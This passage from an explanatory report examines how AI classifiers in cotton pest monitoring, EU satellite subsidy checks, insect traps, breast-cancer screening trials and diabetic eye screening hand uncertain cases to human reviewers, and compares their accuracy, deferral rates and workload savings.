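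Another reason the results probably overstate the system's performance is that Agrawal and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same 2,093 photographs they used for the evaluation. Where several pairs of cut-offs gave the same deferral rate, they kept the best pair. A new season's photographs would be a harder test. The false-alarm curves also leave out missed infestations, which can destroy part of a crop, whereas false alarms lead to worry and unnecessary pesticide use.

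The deferral rate in the field could also differ from the test rate. According to Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management in Cotton*, the app issued 9,619 alerts during the 2021 season, and 52% of them were for no action, compared with a third of the test photographs. A rule based on two counts usually handles empty sheets and heavy catches easily. It abstains mostly on catches near the boundaries at one and eight moths, so the number of photographs deferred in a given season depends largely on how common those catches are.

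The waiting times come from actual use, unlike the accuracy figures. In one deployment, the phone model answered in well under a second, while the server took about seven hours on average, and the most common wait was almost 12 hours. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the delay to patchy internet access, since many phones connect only after the farmer has left the field. In small trials, users were willing to wait up to 24 hours. Wadhwani AI says farmers who ask a local agency for advice on their trap catch wait longer, between a few days and a few weeks. The paper gives no waiting time for the human stage.

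### Did the advice help farmers?

The best evidence on results in the field predates the three-stage system. In 2021 Wadhwani AI compared 577 farmers who used the app with 479 who did not, in 17 districts of five states. Local partner organisations chose the farmers, so this was not a randomised trial.

| Outcome | App users | Comparison farmers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged bolls | 10.3% | 9.6% | 0.09 |
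| Sprays against pink bollworm | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Yield (quintals of 100 kg per acre) | 5.06 | 4.78 | 0.19 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. None of the overall differences meets that threshold, and boll damage was higher with the app.

Wadhwani AI emphasises the results for individual states. Three of these 14 comparisons were significant, and all three favoured the app, with less boll damage and higher yields in Telangana and fewer sprays in Gujarat. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 14, so this is mildly encouraging. But the test for boll damage in Telangana treated 11,880 bolls as independent observations, although they came from 594 farms, 20 from each. Bolls on the same farm face the same moths, so the true uncertainty is larger.

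The study had other problems, most of which Wadhwani AI acknowledges. The pandemic disrupted supervision, and the analysts replaced missing values with zeros. The comparison farmers lived in the same villages as the app users, and the report's glossary describes them as people who might receive the app's advice second-hand. If many did, the study would underestimate any benefit.

Wadhwani AI also claims on its website that the app helps farmers cut pesticide use by 20%, without showing how it got that figure. In the 2021 study, app users sprayed about 13% less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and nobody measured how much pesticide they used.

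Wadhwani AI's models have since become part of a much larger service, India's National Pest Surveillance System, which launched in August 2024 to give farmers advice based on photographs and expert validation. *AI Pest Control to be Widened* (Roy, 2025), an article in the newspaper Mint, reported about 30,000 users by July 2025. Wadhwani AI's page *Early pest alerts for crop protection* lists more than a million farmers reached by January 2026. The page doesn't define "reached", which may not mean that the farmers used the service. It also gives no accuracy figure and doesn't state what share of photographs experts check.

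In *Adoption and Compliance of AI-Enabled Pest Advisories*, Kumar, Prusty and colleagues (2025) studied the national system in the state of Odisha, where most of the farmers they interviewed grew rice. The advisories covered insects and plant diseases such as rice blast. Farmers reported following 418 of 851 advisories, or 49%. For yellow stem borer, a rice pest, they followed 17 of 37 advisories when the infestation was light but only 1 of 10 when it was severe. Kumar and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to the cost and complexity of the recommended treatments.

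Based on these numbers, an expert who corrects 100 advisories would change what happens on only about 49 farms, if farmers treat corrected advice like any other. The study did not check whether the advisories were correct, so it is unclear how many needed correcting.

### Satellite checks on farm subsidies

The European Union pays farmers according to the area they farm and what they do with it. Since January 2023 its member states have had to check farmers' claims with an Area Monitoring System, which uses satellite images to assess every declared parcel. The system combines radar images, which can be taken through cloud, with optical ones. Software then determines whether the land shows the declared type of crop and signs of farming, such as ploughing or mowing.

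Each parcel gets a traffic-light colour. In Ireland, green means the parcel complies, yellow means the result is inconclusive and needs further processing, and red means the parcel appears not to comply and the farmer may lose money, according to the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021).

In Ireland, people review parcels marked red, on which the software has reached a negative finding, but not normally those marked yellow, which it can't decide and which seem the obvious cases for deferral. Irish Farmers Journal's *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025* (2025) explains that yellow parcels are processed further automatically and qualify for payment just as green ones do. Only a red parcel triggers a notification to the farmer, who can accept the finding, dispute it or withdraw the parcel from the claim.

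The Irish figures for red parcels are among the few field measurements of what happens after a farm classifier passes a case to people. Between July and September 2024, the department sent 3,341 notifications about crops that didn't seem to match the claim. This table is based on percentages from Agriland's *How many AMS notifications were sent for incorrect crops?* (2024).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
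| Notifications sent | 3,341 |
| Responses from farmers (92%) | about 3,070 |
| Farmer accepted the finding (43%) | about 1,320 |
| Farmer rejected the finding (53%) | about 1,630 |
| Photographs sent to support a rejection | 1,416 |
| Photographs the department accepted (76%) | about 1,080 |
| Photographs that left the matter open | about 340 |

The 43% and 53% add up to more than the 92% who responded, so they must be shares of the responses and not of all notifications.

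By the department's own judgement, about 1,080 of the 3,341 findings, nearly a third, were wrong. The true share could be higher, since some farmers rejected a finding without sending a photograph and others didn't respond. Photographs with a location stamp settled most of the disputes, leaving about 340 parcels for inspectors to visit. At the time of the report, 29% of those parcels had turned out to have a different crop from the one claimed, and the department was still checking others. The visits were worthwhile, because accepting every disputed claim would have meant paying for crops that weren't there.

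About a third of the crop notifications were false alarms, but the notifications affected only about 0.3% of Ireland's roughly 1.1 million declared parcels. Under the previous system, inspectors selected 5% of herds for land checks. The monitoring service costs €1.13 million a year, but this isn't the full cost of the checks, because Agriland reports no figures for the staff who judge photographs or visit farms.

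The figures also can't show how many wrong claims the software missed. To measure that, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of green and yellow parcels and publish the results.

The type of question affects how often farmers object. In June 2025 the department sent 1,538 notifications about possible artificial surfaces, such as a new building or farm road. Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* (2025) reports that 81% of them received a response by the deadline and that farmers rejected 258 findings, or about a fifth of the responses. The year before, farmers rejected the finding in more than half of their responses about crops. A building may be easier to recognise from space than the difference between two crops, but farmers might also think they are less likely to win a dispute about a building.

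The amount of human review also depends on administrative rules unrelated to the classifier. In 2024 every response about crops required a photograph. In June 2025 farmers needed one only to reject a finding. For the 2026 round, Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS notifications begin issuing for land use queries* (2026) reports that the department again wants a photograph for each notified parcel. Even if the number of red parcels stays the same, this change could greatly increase the number of photographs people have to judge.

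Other countries send some inconclusive parcels to people, but the available figures come from companies that sell monitoring services. Planet, a satellite company, claims that its sharper images reduced the number of inconclusive parcels in Slovenia by 73% and saved more than €1 million a year in manual checks. A large improvement is plausible because Slovenia has many small, narrow fields that can't be monitored reliably with the free public satellite images. But Planet doesn't report what share of parcels was inconclusive before. A 73% reduction would leave 5.4% of parcels inconclusive if the original share was 20%, or about 0.5% if it was 2%. An agency planning its staffing needs to know the remaining share and how many of the newly decided parcels were decided correctly.

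In *Area Monitoring Service*, another company, Sinergise, describes the public images more cautiously. It considers them too coarse to justify strict penalties on their own, but good enough to replace a 5% sample of claims with routine monitoring of all claims, especially when supported by expert judgement. The Irish crop figures fit this view fairly well, since automatic penalties for every red parcel would have punished more than a thousand farmers whose crops the department later accepted as correctly declared.

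### Insect traps and identification apps

The cotton system uses box scores to decide whether to trust a count, but those scores may be a weak guide for traps full of overlapping insects. In *Counting with Confidence*, Gao, Stevens and Cielniak (2025) studied yellow water traps, where floating insects can hide one another. They stirred the water with a stick while a phone took a picture every two seconds, and trained a model to predict how accurate each picture's count was.

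They defined this accuracy as

correct detections / (correct detections + false detections + missed insects)

Suppose a trap contains 40 target insects and the detector finds 36 of them, misses 4 and mistakes 5 other objects for insects. Its accuracy is 36 / (36 + 5 + 4), or 0.80, but its count is 41, only one too high, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. A rule that defers every picture below 0.85 would send this one to a reviewer for very little benefit. If a farmer's decision depends only on the count, it is better to use a rule like the one in the cotton app, which checks whether the doubt would change the advice.

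On its own, the average score of the boxes explained only 15% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. The number of insects detected explained 29%, and a measure of image quality 27%. A model that combined these with measures of sharpness, clutter and clustering explained 78%, up from 67% for an earlier version without image quality, clutter and clustering. The newer model's typical error was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

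These are laboratory results with artificial insects between 0.75 and 2 centimetres long. Real aphids are much smaller, and in earlier work the group's detector scored 74.8% on them, compared with 97.1% on the artificial ones. Gao and colleagues did not set a threshold for deferral or ask anyone to review the doubtful pictures. A person can't count insects hidden under others either, so stirring the trap and taking another picture might be more useful than a review.

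Some identification apps abstain without having a reviewer. Iowa State University (2025) describes InsectNet, which identifies more than 2,500 insect species from photographs and labels an insect as uncertain when it can't make a reliable identification. The university reports an accuracy of more than 96% but not how often the app abstains, which makes the figure hard to judge. The announcement doesn't mention any way to pass an uncertain photograph to a specialist, so farmers may have to find an entomologist themselves.

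A 2026 field test at the University of Minnesota shows what can go wrong when an automated trap reports a count without deferring. The Trapview AURA trap attracts moths with ultraviolet light, catches them on a sticky surface and photographs them, and its software identifies the species. The university ran one near a traditional light trap, whose catch people identify by hand. In *Can AI improve insect monitoring?*, Dwyer, Yu and Yang report the preliminary results.

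The automated trap recorded a peak of western bean cutworm, a pest of maize and beans, in early June. The researchers checked the photographs and found that the moths were probably celery loopers, a minor pest of similar size and colour. The traditional trap recorded a cutworm peak in mid-June, which the automated trap did not detect. Growers use the timing of the peak to decide when to inspect and spray their fields, so a grower who relied on the automated trap could have inspected or sprayed too early and then missed the real flight.

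The study covered one site in one season with few pests. Dwyer and colleagues don't report how confident the software was about the loopers, so it is unclear whether a threshold would have sent those photographs to an entomologist. The software may have missed the mid-June peak because it failed to recognise the cutworms, or the trap may not have caught them, in which case an entomologist would have found nothing in the photographs to correct.

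## What have breast-screening studies found?

Breast screening offers much better evidence than farming because programmes record each radiologist's decisions and can later count interval cancers among the women they cleared. Researchers have used these records to simulate systems that leave some mammograms unread by radiologists, and have tested more cautious arrangements on women attending screening. In every live study described here, at least one radiologist still read each mammogram.

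### Ordinary double reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the report on the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues, includes 201,079 women in Germany whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. Out of every 1,000 women, 109 had a mammogram that went to a consensus conference, a joint discussion with a head radiologist. Radiologists recalled 38 of the 1,000 for further tests, 10 had a biopsy, and 6 turned out to have cancer.

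Recall rates vary a lot between countries. In the north-east of Scotland, where a third reader decides when the first two disagree, de Vries and colleagues report a rate of 4.5%. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the rate was 2.0% among women whose mammograms had ordinary double reading, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. An AI system's results are therefore best compared with those of double reading in the same programme.

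Double reading also misses cancers. Its sensitivity in MASAI was 73.8% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so about a quarter of the cancers were found between screening rounds. A simulation that treats the radiologists' past decisions as correct can't count those cancers or credit an AI system for finding them.

### Early simulations

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, estimated what would happen if radiologists never saw the exams that a classifier rated least likely to show cancer. They used 2,654 exams, 653 of them with cancer, which 101 radiologists had read for earlier research. Transpara, a commercial program, gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. Its developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of normal exams receive each score.

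Clearing every exam with a score of 5 or less saved 47% of the readings but left 7% of the cancer cases unread. Clearing only scores 1 and 2 saved 17% of the readings and left 1% of the cancer cases unread. If a programme finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, or 60 per 10,000, the higher cut-off would leave about 4 of those 60 unread, and the lower one would leave fewer than one.

These percentages may be too high or too low for a real screening programme. About half of the exams came from ordinary clinical practice, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound. If a cancer hardly shows on a mammogram, leaving the mammogram unread makes little difference, because a radiologist would probably miss the cancer too. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues show one such case, which had a very low score and was not recalled by any of the six radiologists who read it.

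In a later simulation, AI had a larger role, clearing the exams that looked normal and recalling the women whose exams looked most suspicious, while radiologists read only the middle group. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that this reduced workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with non-inferior sensitivity, meaning that sensitivity was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had chosen in advance.

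The German simulation by Leibig and colleagues, which also left the uncertain exams to a radiologist, shows why this division of labour can work even with a classifier that is worse than the people it assists. On exams from two new sites, the results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Classifier deciding everything | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Classifier deciding confident cases, radiologist the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

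The classifier performed worse than the radiologist overall but did better on the exams it classified with high confidence. Leibig and colleagues could also adjust the thresholds for different aims. One setting correctly cleared 73.8% of exams and raised specificity to 95.9%, while sensitivity stayed about the same as the radiologist's. A more cautious setting cleared 44.5% and raised sensitivity to 91.8%, but specificity fell to 92.6%.

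The study's comparison is with a single radiologist before the consensus conference. Double reading would have had a sensitivity of 100% in this dataset because it left out interval cancers. Vara, which developed the classifier, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

More recent software seems to offer a better trade-off between workload and missed cancers than the 2019 version. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a simulation on 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. Radiologists would have had about 70% less to read, and the system would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. The images and the women differed from those of 2019, so newer software may not account for the whole improvement.

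### Letting AI decide only when it is certain

Most of these simulations rely on how suspicious the AI rates an exam. Verboom and colleagues (*Radiology*, August 2025) added a separate measure of how uncertain that rating is. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a summary by RSNA, which owns the journal, describes 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening found 332 cancers, and 34 interval cancers appeared later.

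For each exam, the AI model estimated the probability of cancer. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region, and used it to sort the exams:

- If the model was certain and the probability was below a threshold, the exam counted as normal.
- If the model was certain and the probability was above the threshold, the woman was due for recall.
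- If the model was uncertain, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

Verboom and colleagues chose the thresholds on one half of the women and tested them on the other.

The model was certain about 38.1% of the exams, so radiologists would have had 38.1% less to read. The deferral rate was 61.9%, which is high for a system meant to save labour. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. (Some press reports misprint these figures as percentages, which would mean recalling almost a quarter of all women.)

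The uncertainty measure separated easy exams from difficult ones. Verboom and colleagues checked this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams, so deferring those exams to them doesn't remove all of the errors.

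The exams with certain answers contained 9.8 cancers per 1,000, slightly more than the 8.6 among the uncertain ones, because the model could produce certain answers for obvious tumours as well as for clearly normal breasts. On the exams with certain answers, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading.

Two women's exams illustrate the rule. A 67-year-old had an invasive cancer that both radiologists noticed. The model's score was too low for a recall, but its uncertainty was 0.86, so her exam would have gone to radiologists anyway. A 52-year-old had ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. One radiologist had seen nothing, the other had found her exam suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall. The model would have passed her exam as normal with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. According to RSNA, hers was the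 only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed in this way.

The half of the study's data used for testing contained only about 17 interval cancers, too few to show much about them. The study also measured workload in readings rather than hours, so if uncertain exams take longer to read, removing 38% of the readings will save less than 38% of the time. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so their exams would make up a larger share of what radiologists read.

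The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. At this recall rate, that is four or five women in every 1,000 screened. Verboom suggested that radiologists could check these recalls as well. One extra reading for each would reduce the workload saving by less than half a percentage point, and a person would then look at the images before a woman is told that she may have cancer.

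### One reader or two in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a less radical change and has the strongest design of these studies. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI score determined only how many radiologists read each exam, so this was not true deferral. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

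If about 10 in every 100 exams have a score of 10 and are read twice, and the other 90 are read once, the total is 110 readings. Reading every exam twice would take 200, so the expected saving is 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that the trial measured a reduction of 44.2%.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The interval cancer rates in this table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other figures come from the meta-analysis and Diagnostic Imaging.

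| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In 2023, Lång and colleagues published in *The Lancet Oncology* an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists in this analysis recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it, and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

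The main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because a programme that saves labour by overlooking cancers would see more of them appear before the next screen. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). In a trial of this size, the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 women with interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to almost a fifth more. This shows non-inferiority, but not that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

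Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening, and only a small part from fewer cancers missed. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI support, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

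Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Yet the total found, including interval cancers, was about 8.0 per 1,000 with AI support and 6.8 without. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screen, and finding them sooner is a benefit if early treatment helps. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. The expert panel considers a benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but small invasive tumours can be overdiagnosed too, and later screening rounds would be a better test.

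Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics in the AI group, and higher sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts (71.1% compared with 60.0%). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* quotes their conclusion that the method "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". That conclusion applies to a system in which a radiologist reads every exam.

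Other prospective studies used AI in different ways. ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers. In AI-STREAM, in South Korea, radiologists reading alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The meta-analysis combines these two studies with MASAI and reports a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

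A larger study could narrow the range for interval cancers. The British government announced one in February 2025, the EDITH trial, with plans to include about 700,000 women, more than six times as many as in MASAI.

### An extra look in Scotland

GEMINI, the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, combined a live test with modelling, and its headline figures draw on both. In the live part, two people read each of 10,889 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, a panel of senior readers reviewed the images with the suspicious regions outlined. The AI also analysed all the other exams without showing readers the results, which let the researchers calculate afterwards what would have happened if it had replaced some second readings.

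| Workflow | Evidence | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers compared with routine reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review when only the AI suggests a recall | live | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader see nothing suspicious | modelled | −37% | −12.2% | none lost |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | modelled | −44% | −5.8% | 1 lost |
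| First two rows combined | part live, part modelled | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |

The panel reviewed 1,345 exams and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. This one-in-five proportion is close to the centre's usual rate. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the additional 11 were an increase of 10.4%. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade DCIS.

The panel dismissed the other 1,290 suggestions, and most reviews took less than 30 seconds. In more than half of these cases, the readers could see on an earlier mammogram that the region hadn't changed. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, and enabling it to do so might eliminate much of this extra work.

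The savings are less certain because they come from the modelled part of the study. The calculation assumes that the first reader would work just as carefully when the second reader is software instead of a colleague. Readers might also do better or worse with fewer exams to read. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they don't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers.

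The live test also had practical problems that a test on old files would have missed. A fault in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. The AI rejected 1,260 exams, about a tenth of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. If the rejected exams still needed ordinary double reading, a 31% saving on the rest would be about 28% across all the exams the AI received.

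### Radiologists choose whether to use AI in Germany

PRAIM was the largest of these studies, with 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, but it wasn't randomised. Radiologists decided for each exam whether to use the AI software. The software tagged 56.7% of all exams as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a "safety net" warning only if the radiologist had just judged the exam unsuspicious.

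Radiologists were free to choose which exams to read with the AI software, and this caused a serious bias. Some used it for the exams tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the difficult ones, partly because that program had a better zoom function. As a result, the exams read without AI contained more cancers than they would have by chance. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and give more weight to comparable exams in the two groups. The correction held up when they tested it in several ways, but it can't fully replace random assignment.

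The table below shows the results per 1,000 women after the correction. The last column is a scenario Eisemann and colleagues modelled afterwards, in which nobody reads the exams tagged as normal.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, "normal" exams unread (modelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Consensus conferences | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |

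In PRAIM, AI support was associated with 17.6% more cancers found (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Over half of the increase was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2. The concern about overdiagnosis is therefore stronger than in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues had no data on interval cancers when they published, so they could not tell whether women screened with AI support had fewer missed cancers.

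The safety net probably explains part of the increase. It appeared for 2,233 exams, and radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them, since the warning went to one reader at a time.

The 43% saving in reading time comes from comparing exams tagged as normal, which took 39 seconds on average, with all other exams. The medians were 16 seconds for exams tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag or warning. Exams that the AI classifies as normal are probably quicker to read even without a tag, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI, so it is unknown how much time the tag itself saved.

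In the modelled scenario, a programme would read 56.7% fewer exams and still find 16.7% more cancers than without AI. This gain is slightly smaller than before, and it comes entirely from the exams that radiologists continue to read with AI support.

### A Spanish comparison with unread exams

The AITIC trial in Córdoba came closest to testing true deferral in a working programme, although every exam also had standard double reading. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the trial's registration, describes strategies in which people read only the exams with a Transpara score above 7. In the version tested, two radiologists read those exams with AI support.

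OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Allegretto reports that recalls also rose by nearly 15%, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

The strategy can find more cancers even though radiologists skip almost two thirds of the exams, because AI helps them read the rest. The trial therefore tested two changes at once, clearing exams and assisting radiologists. The effect of clearing alone depends on how many cancers the ordinary readers found among the cleared exams and how many interval cancers later appeared in that group.

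### Should AI clear mammograms alone?

The best argument for leaving some mammograms unread is that radiologists find so few cancers in them. In PRAIM, the AI tagged 262,055 exams as normal. Two radiologists read each of these exams and found 45 cancers, or one in about 5,800 exams. Finding each cancer took an average of more than 11,600 readings, or about 125 hours of a radiologist's time at 39 seconds per reading. The same exams led to 3,067 recalls, so for each woman with cancer, about 67 others came back for tests they didn't need. In the study as a whole, that ratio was about six to one.

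Radiologists might also read more accurately if AI removed the exams least likely to show cancer. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that abnormalities are easier to detect when they are more common. If AI removed the lowest-risk half of the exams, cancers would be nearly twice as common in the remaining half as in all the exams together. Simulations leave this effect out because they replay past readings.

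However, the 45 cancers include only those the radiologists found. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear later as interval cancers, which PRAIM has yet to report. The "normal" tag may also have affected how carefully the radiologists looked. Among exams tagged as normal, they found one cancer in about 7,700 with AI support (20 cancers) and one in about 4,300 without it (25 cancers). These counts are small, and the radiologists' selective use of the software could explain the difference. But if the tag made them less attentive, more careful reading would have found more cancers in the AI-supported group.

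The number of cancers missed by leaving exams unread also depends heavily on the threshold. MASAI's threshold worked well for choosing between one reader and two, but it would be a poor way to decide which exams to leave unread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, on Norwegian mammograms, the Transpara version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If nobody had read the exams with lower scores, almost 13% of those cancers would have been missed. A newer version reduced this to 6.5%, but it did no better on interval cancers, more than half of which scored below 10 with either version.

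An AI's recall rate can also drift when its threshold setting stays the same. At the Scottish centre, the AI suggested a recall for 14.6% of women during GEMINI, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same sensitivity setting. De Vries and colleagues suspect natural variation or an update to the mammography machines' software. The vendor had recommended recalibration, but there was no time for it. In GEMINI, the increase meant more work for the senior readers, who could see it happening. A decrease would be more dangerous in a system that clears exams without human review, because nobody would look at the images with missed cancers.

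Women's preferences are another reason not to leave mammograms to AI alone. Verboom said studies find that women who attend screening view AI positively, but that most want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She expects that some women's mammograms will eventually be read without a radiologist, but said, "We're not there yet," RSNA reports. Eisemann and colleagues also want the risks, benefits and legal implications assessed before AI replaces human double reading. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* praised MASAI for using AI as support and "not as a substitute for the radiologist".

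For now, having one radiologist read low-risk exams looks better than having none. Single reading is supported by a randomised trial and keeps much of the saving. If one radiologist had read each exam that the Córdoba strategy cleared, the programme would have saved about 32% of its readings instead of 64%. Whether to remove that reader depends on how many cancers he or she would find alone, which PRAIM couldn't measure because two people read every exam.

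A programme that removed the last reader would need a way to detect missed cancers before they appeared as interval cancers. It could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared exams. But if they found cancer in only one exam in 5,800, as in PRAIM, a sample of 10,000 would yield one or two cases, too few to distinguish a safe threshold from one that misses twice as many cancers.

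## What happens in eye, skin and cell screening?

In the live breast-screening studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Some eye and skin services don't require a person to review every image. Scotland has used automatic grading software in diabetic eye screening since 2011, and hospitals in south-east England are introducing a classifier that can discharge people with harmless skin lesions before a dermatologist has seen them.

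The next step after a deferral also varies more in these fields. It can be another look at the same picture, a new photograph or a hospital appointment.

### Possible disease and poor pictures

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age, so people with diabetes in England have their retinas photographed every year or two. Graders examine more than 12 million of these pictures a year and refer people with sight-threatening damage to hospital.

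Software can defer an eye photograph because it shows possible disease or because it is too poor to grade. A grader can usually tell from the same photograph whether disease is present. If a cataract hides the retina, however, looking at the photograph again won't help, and someone may have to examine the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light.

An early test in south London, *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (2011), reported the two groups separately. The simplest version of the software looked for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, in one picture of each eye. A broader version used two pictures of each eye and also looked for blots of blood and fatty deposits.

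| | Simple search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| People cleared, out of 8,267 | 3,147 (38.1%) | 2,183 (26.4%) |
| People with referable disease sent to graders | 578 of 587 | 582 of 587 |
| People with unassessable pictures sent to graders | 337 of 346 | 343 of 346 |

The wider search sent 964 more people to graders than the simple search, including four more with referable disease (serious enough for a hospital referral) and six more with unassessable pictures. Neither search cleared any of the 192 people with the more severe grades of retinopathy. But the simple search cleared nine people whose pictures graders considered unassessable, so their "no disease" results had little basis.

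### Eight systems on the same London patients

In England's largest comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran images from 202,886 past screening visits in north-east London through eight commercial systems. They counted a result as positive if the software found any retinopathy, could not assess the image or failed for a technical reason. In a working programme, all of these cases would go to a grader.

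The systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the referable cases. Their false-positive rates varied far more, from 4.3% to 61.4% among people with no visible retinopathy. Out of 1,000 such people, graders would have to review 43 with one system and 614 with another.

The extra work would also be spread unevenly across patient groups. A single system's false-positive rate could vary by up to 44 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation. Cataracts may explain part of this, since they are more common in older people and make the retina harder to photograph.

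Human graders also miss serious disease. Across two London programmes, the first grader correctly referred 96.4% of 5,773 cases of active proliferative retinopathy, the most severe kind, in which new blood vessels grow, but only 91.7% of cases among people aged 75 or over. The eight systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases. Rudnicka and colleagues note that comparisons between the systems and the first grader favour the grader, because only 10% of the people whom the first grader considers free of retinopathy get a second grading. Most cases that the first grader misses are therefore not counted.

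The software has improved since an earlier evaluation in the same part of London. According to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025), Tufail and colleagues found in 2017 that a system called EyeArt wrongly flagged 80% of people without retinopathy. The later comparison of eight systems included a newer version of EyeArt, and the highest false-positive rate among them was 61.4%.

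Both evaluations used stored pictures, so they can't show whether fewer people would lose their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) points out that most evidence on AI in eye screening likewise concerns accuracy, not what happens to patients.

### When studies leave out the ungradable pictures

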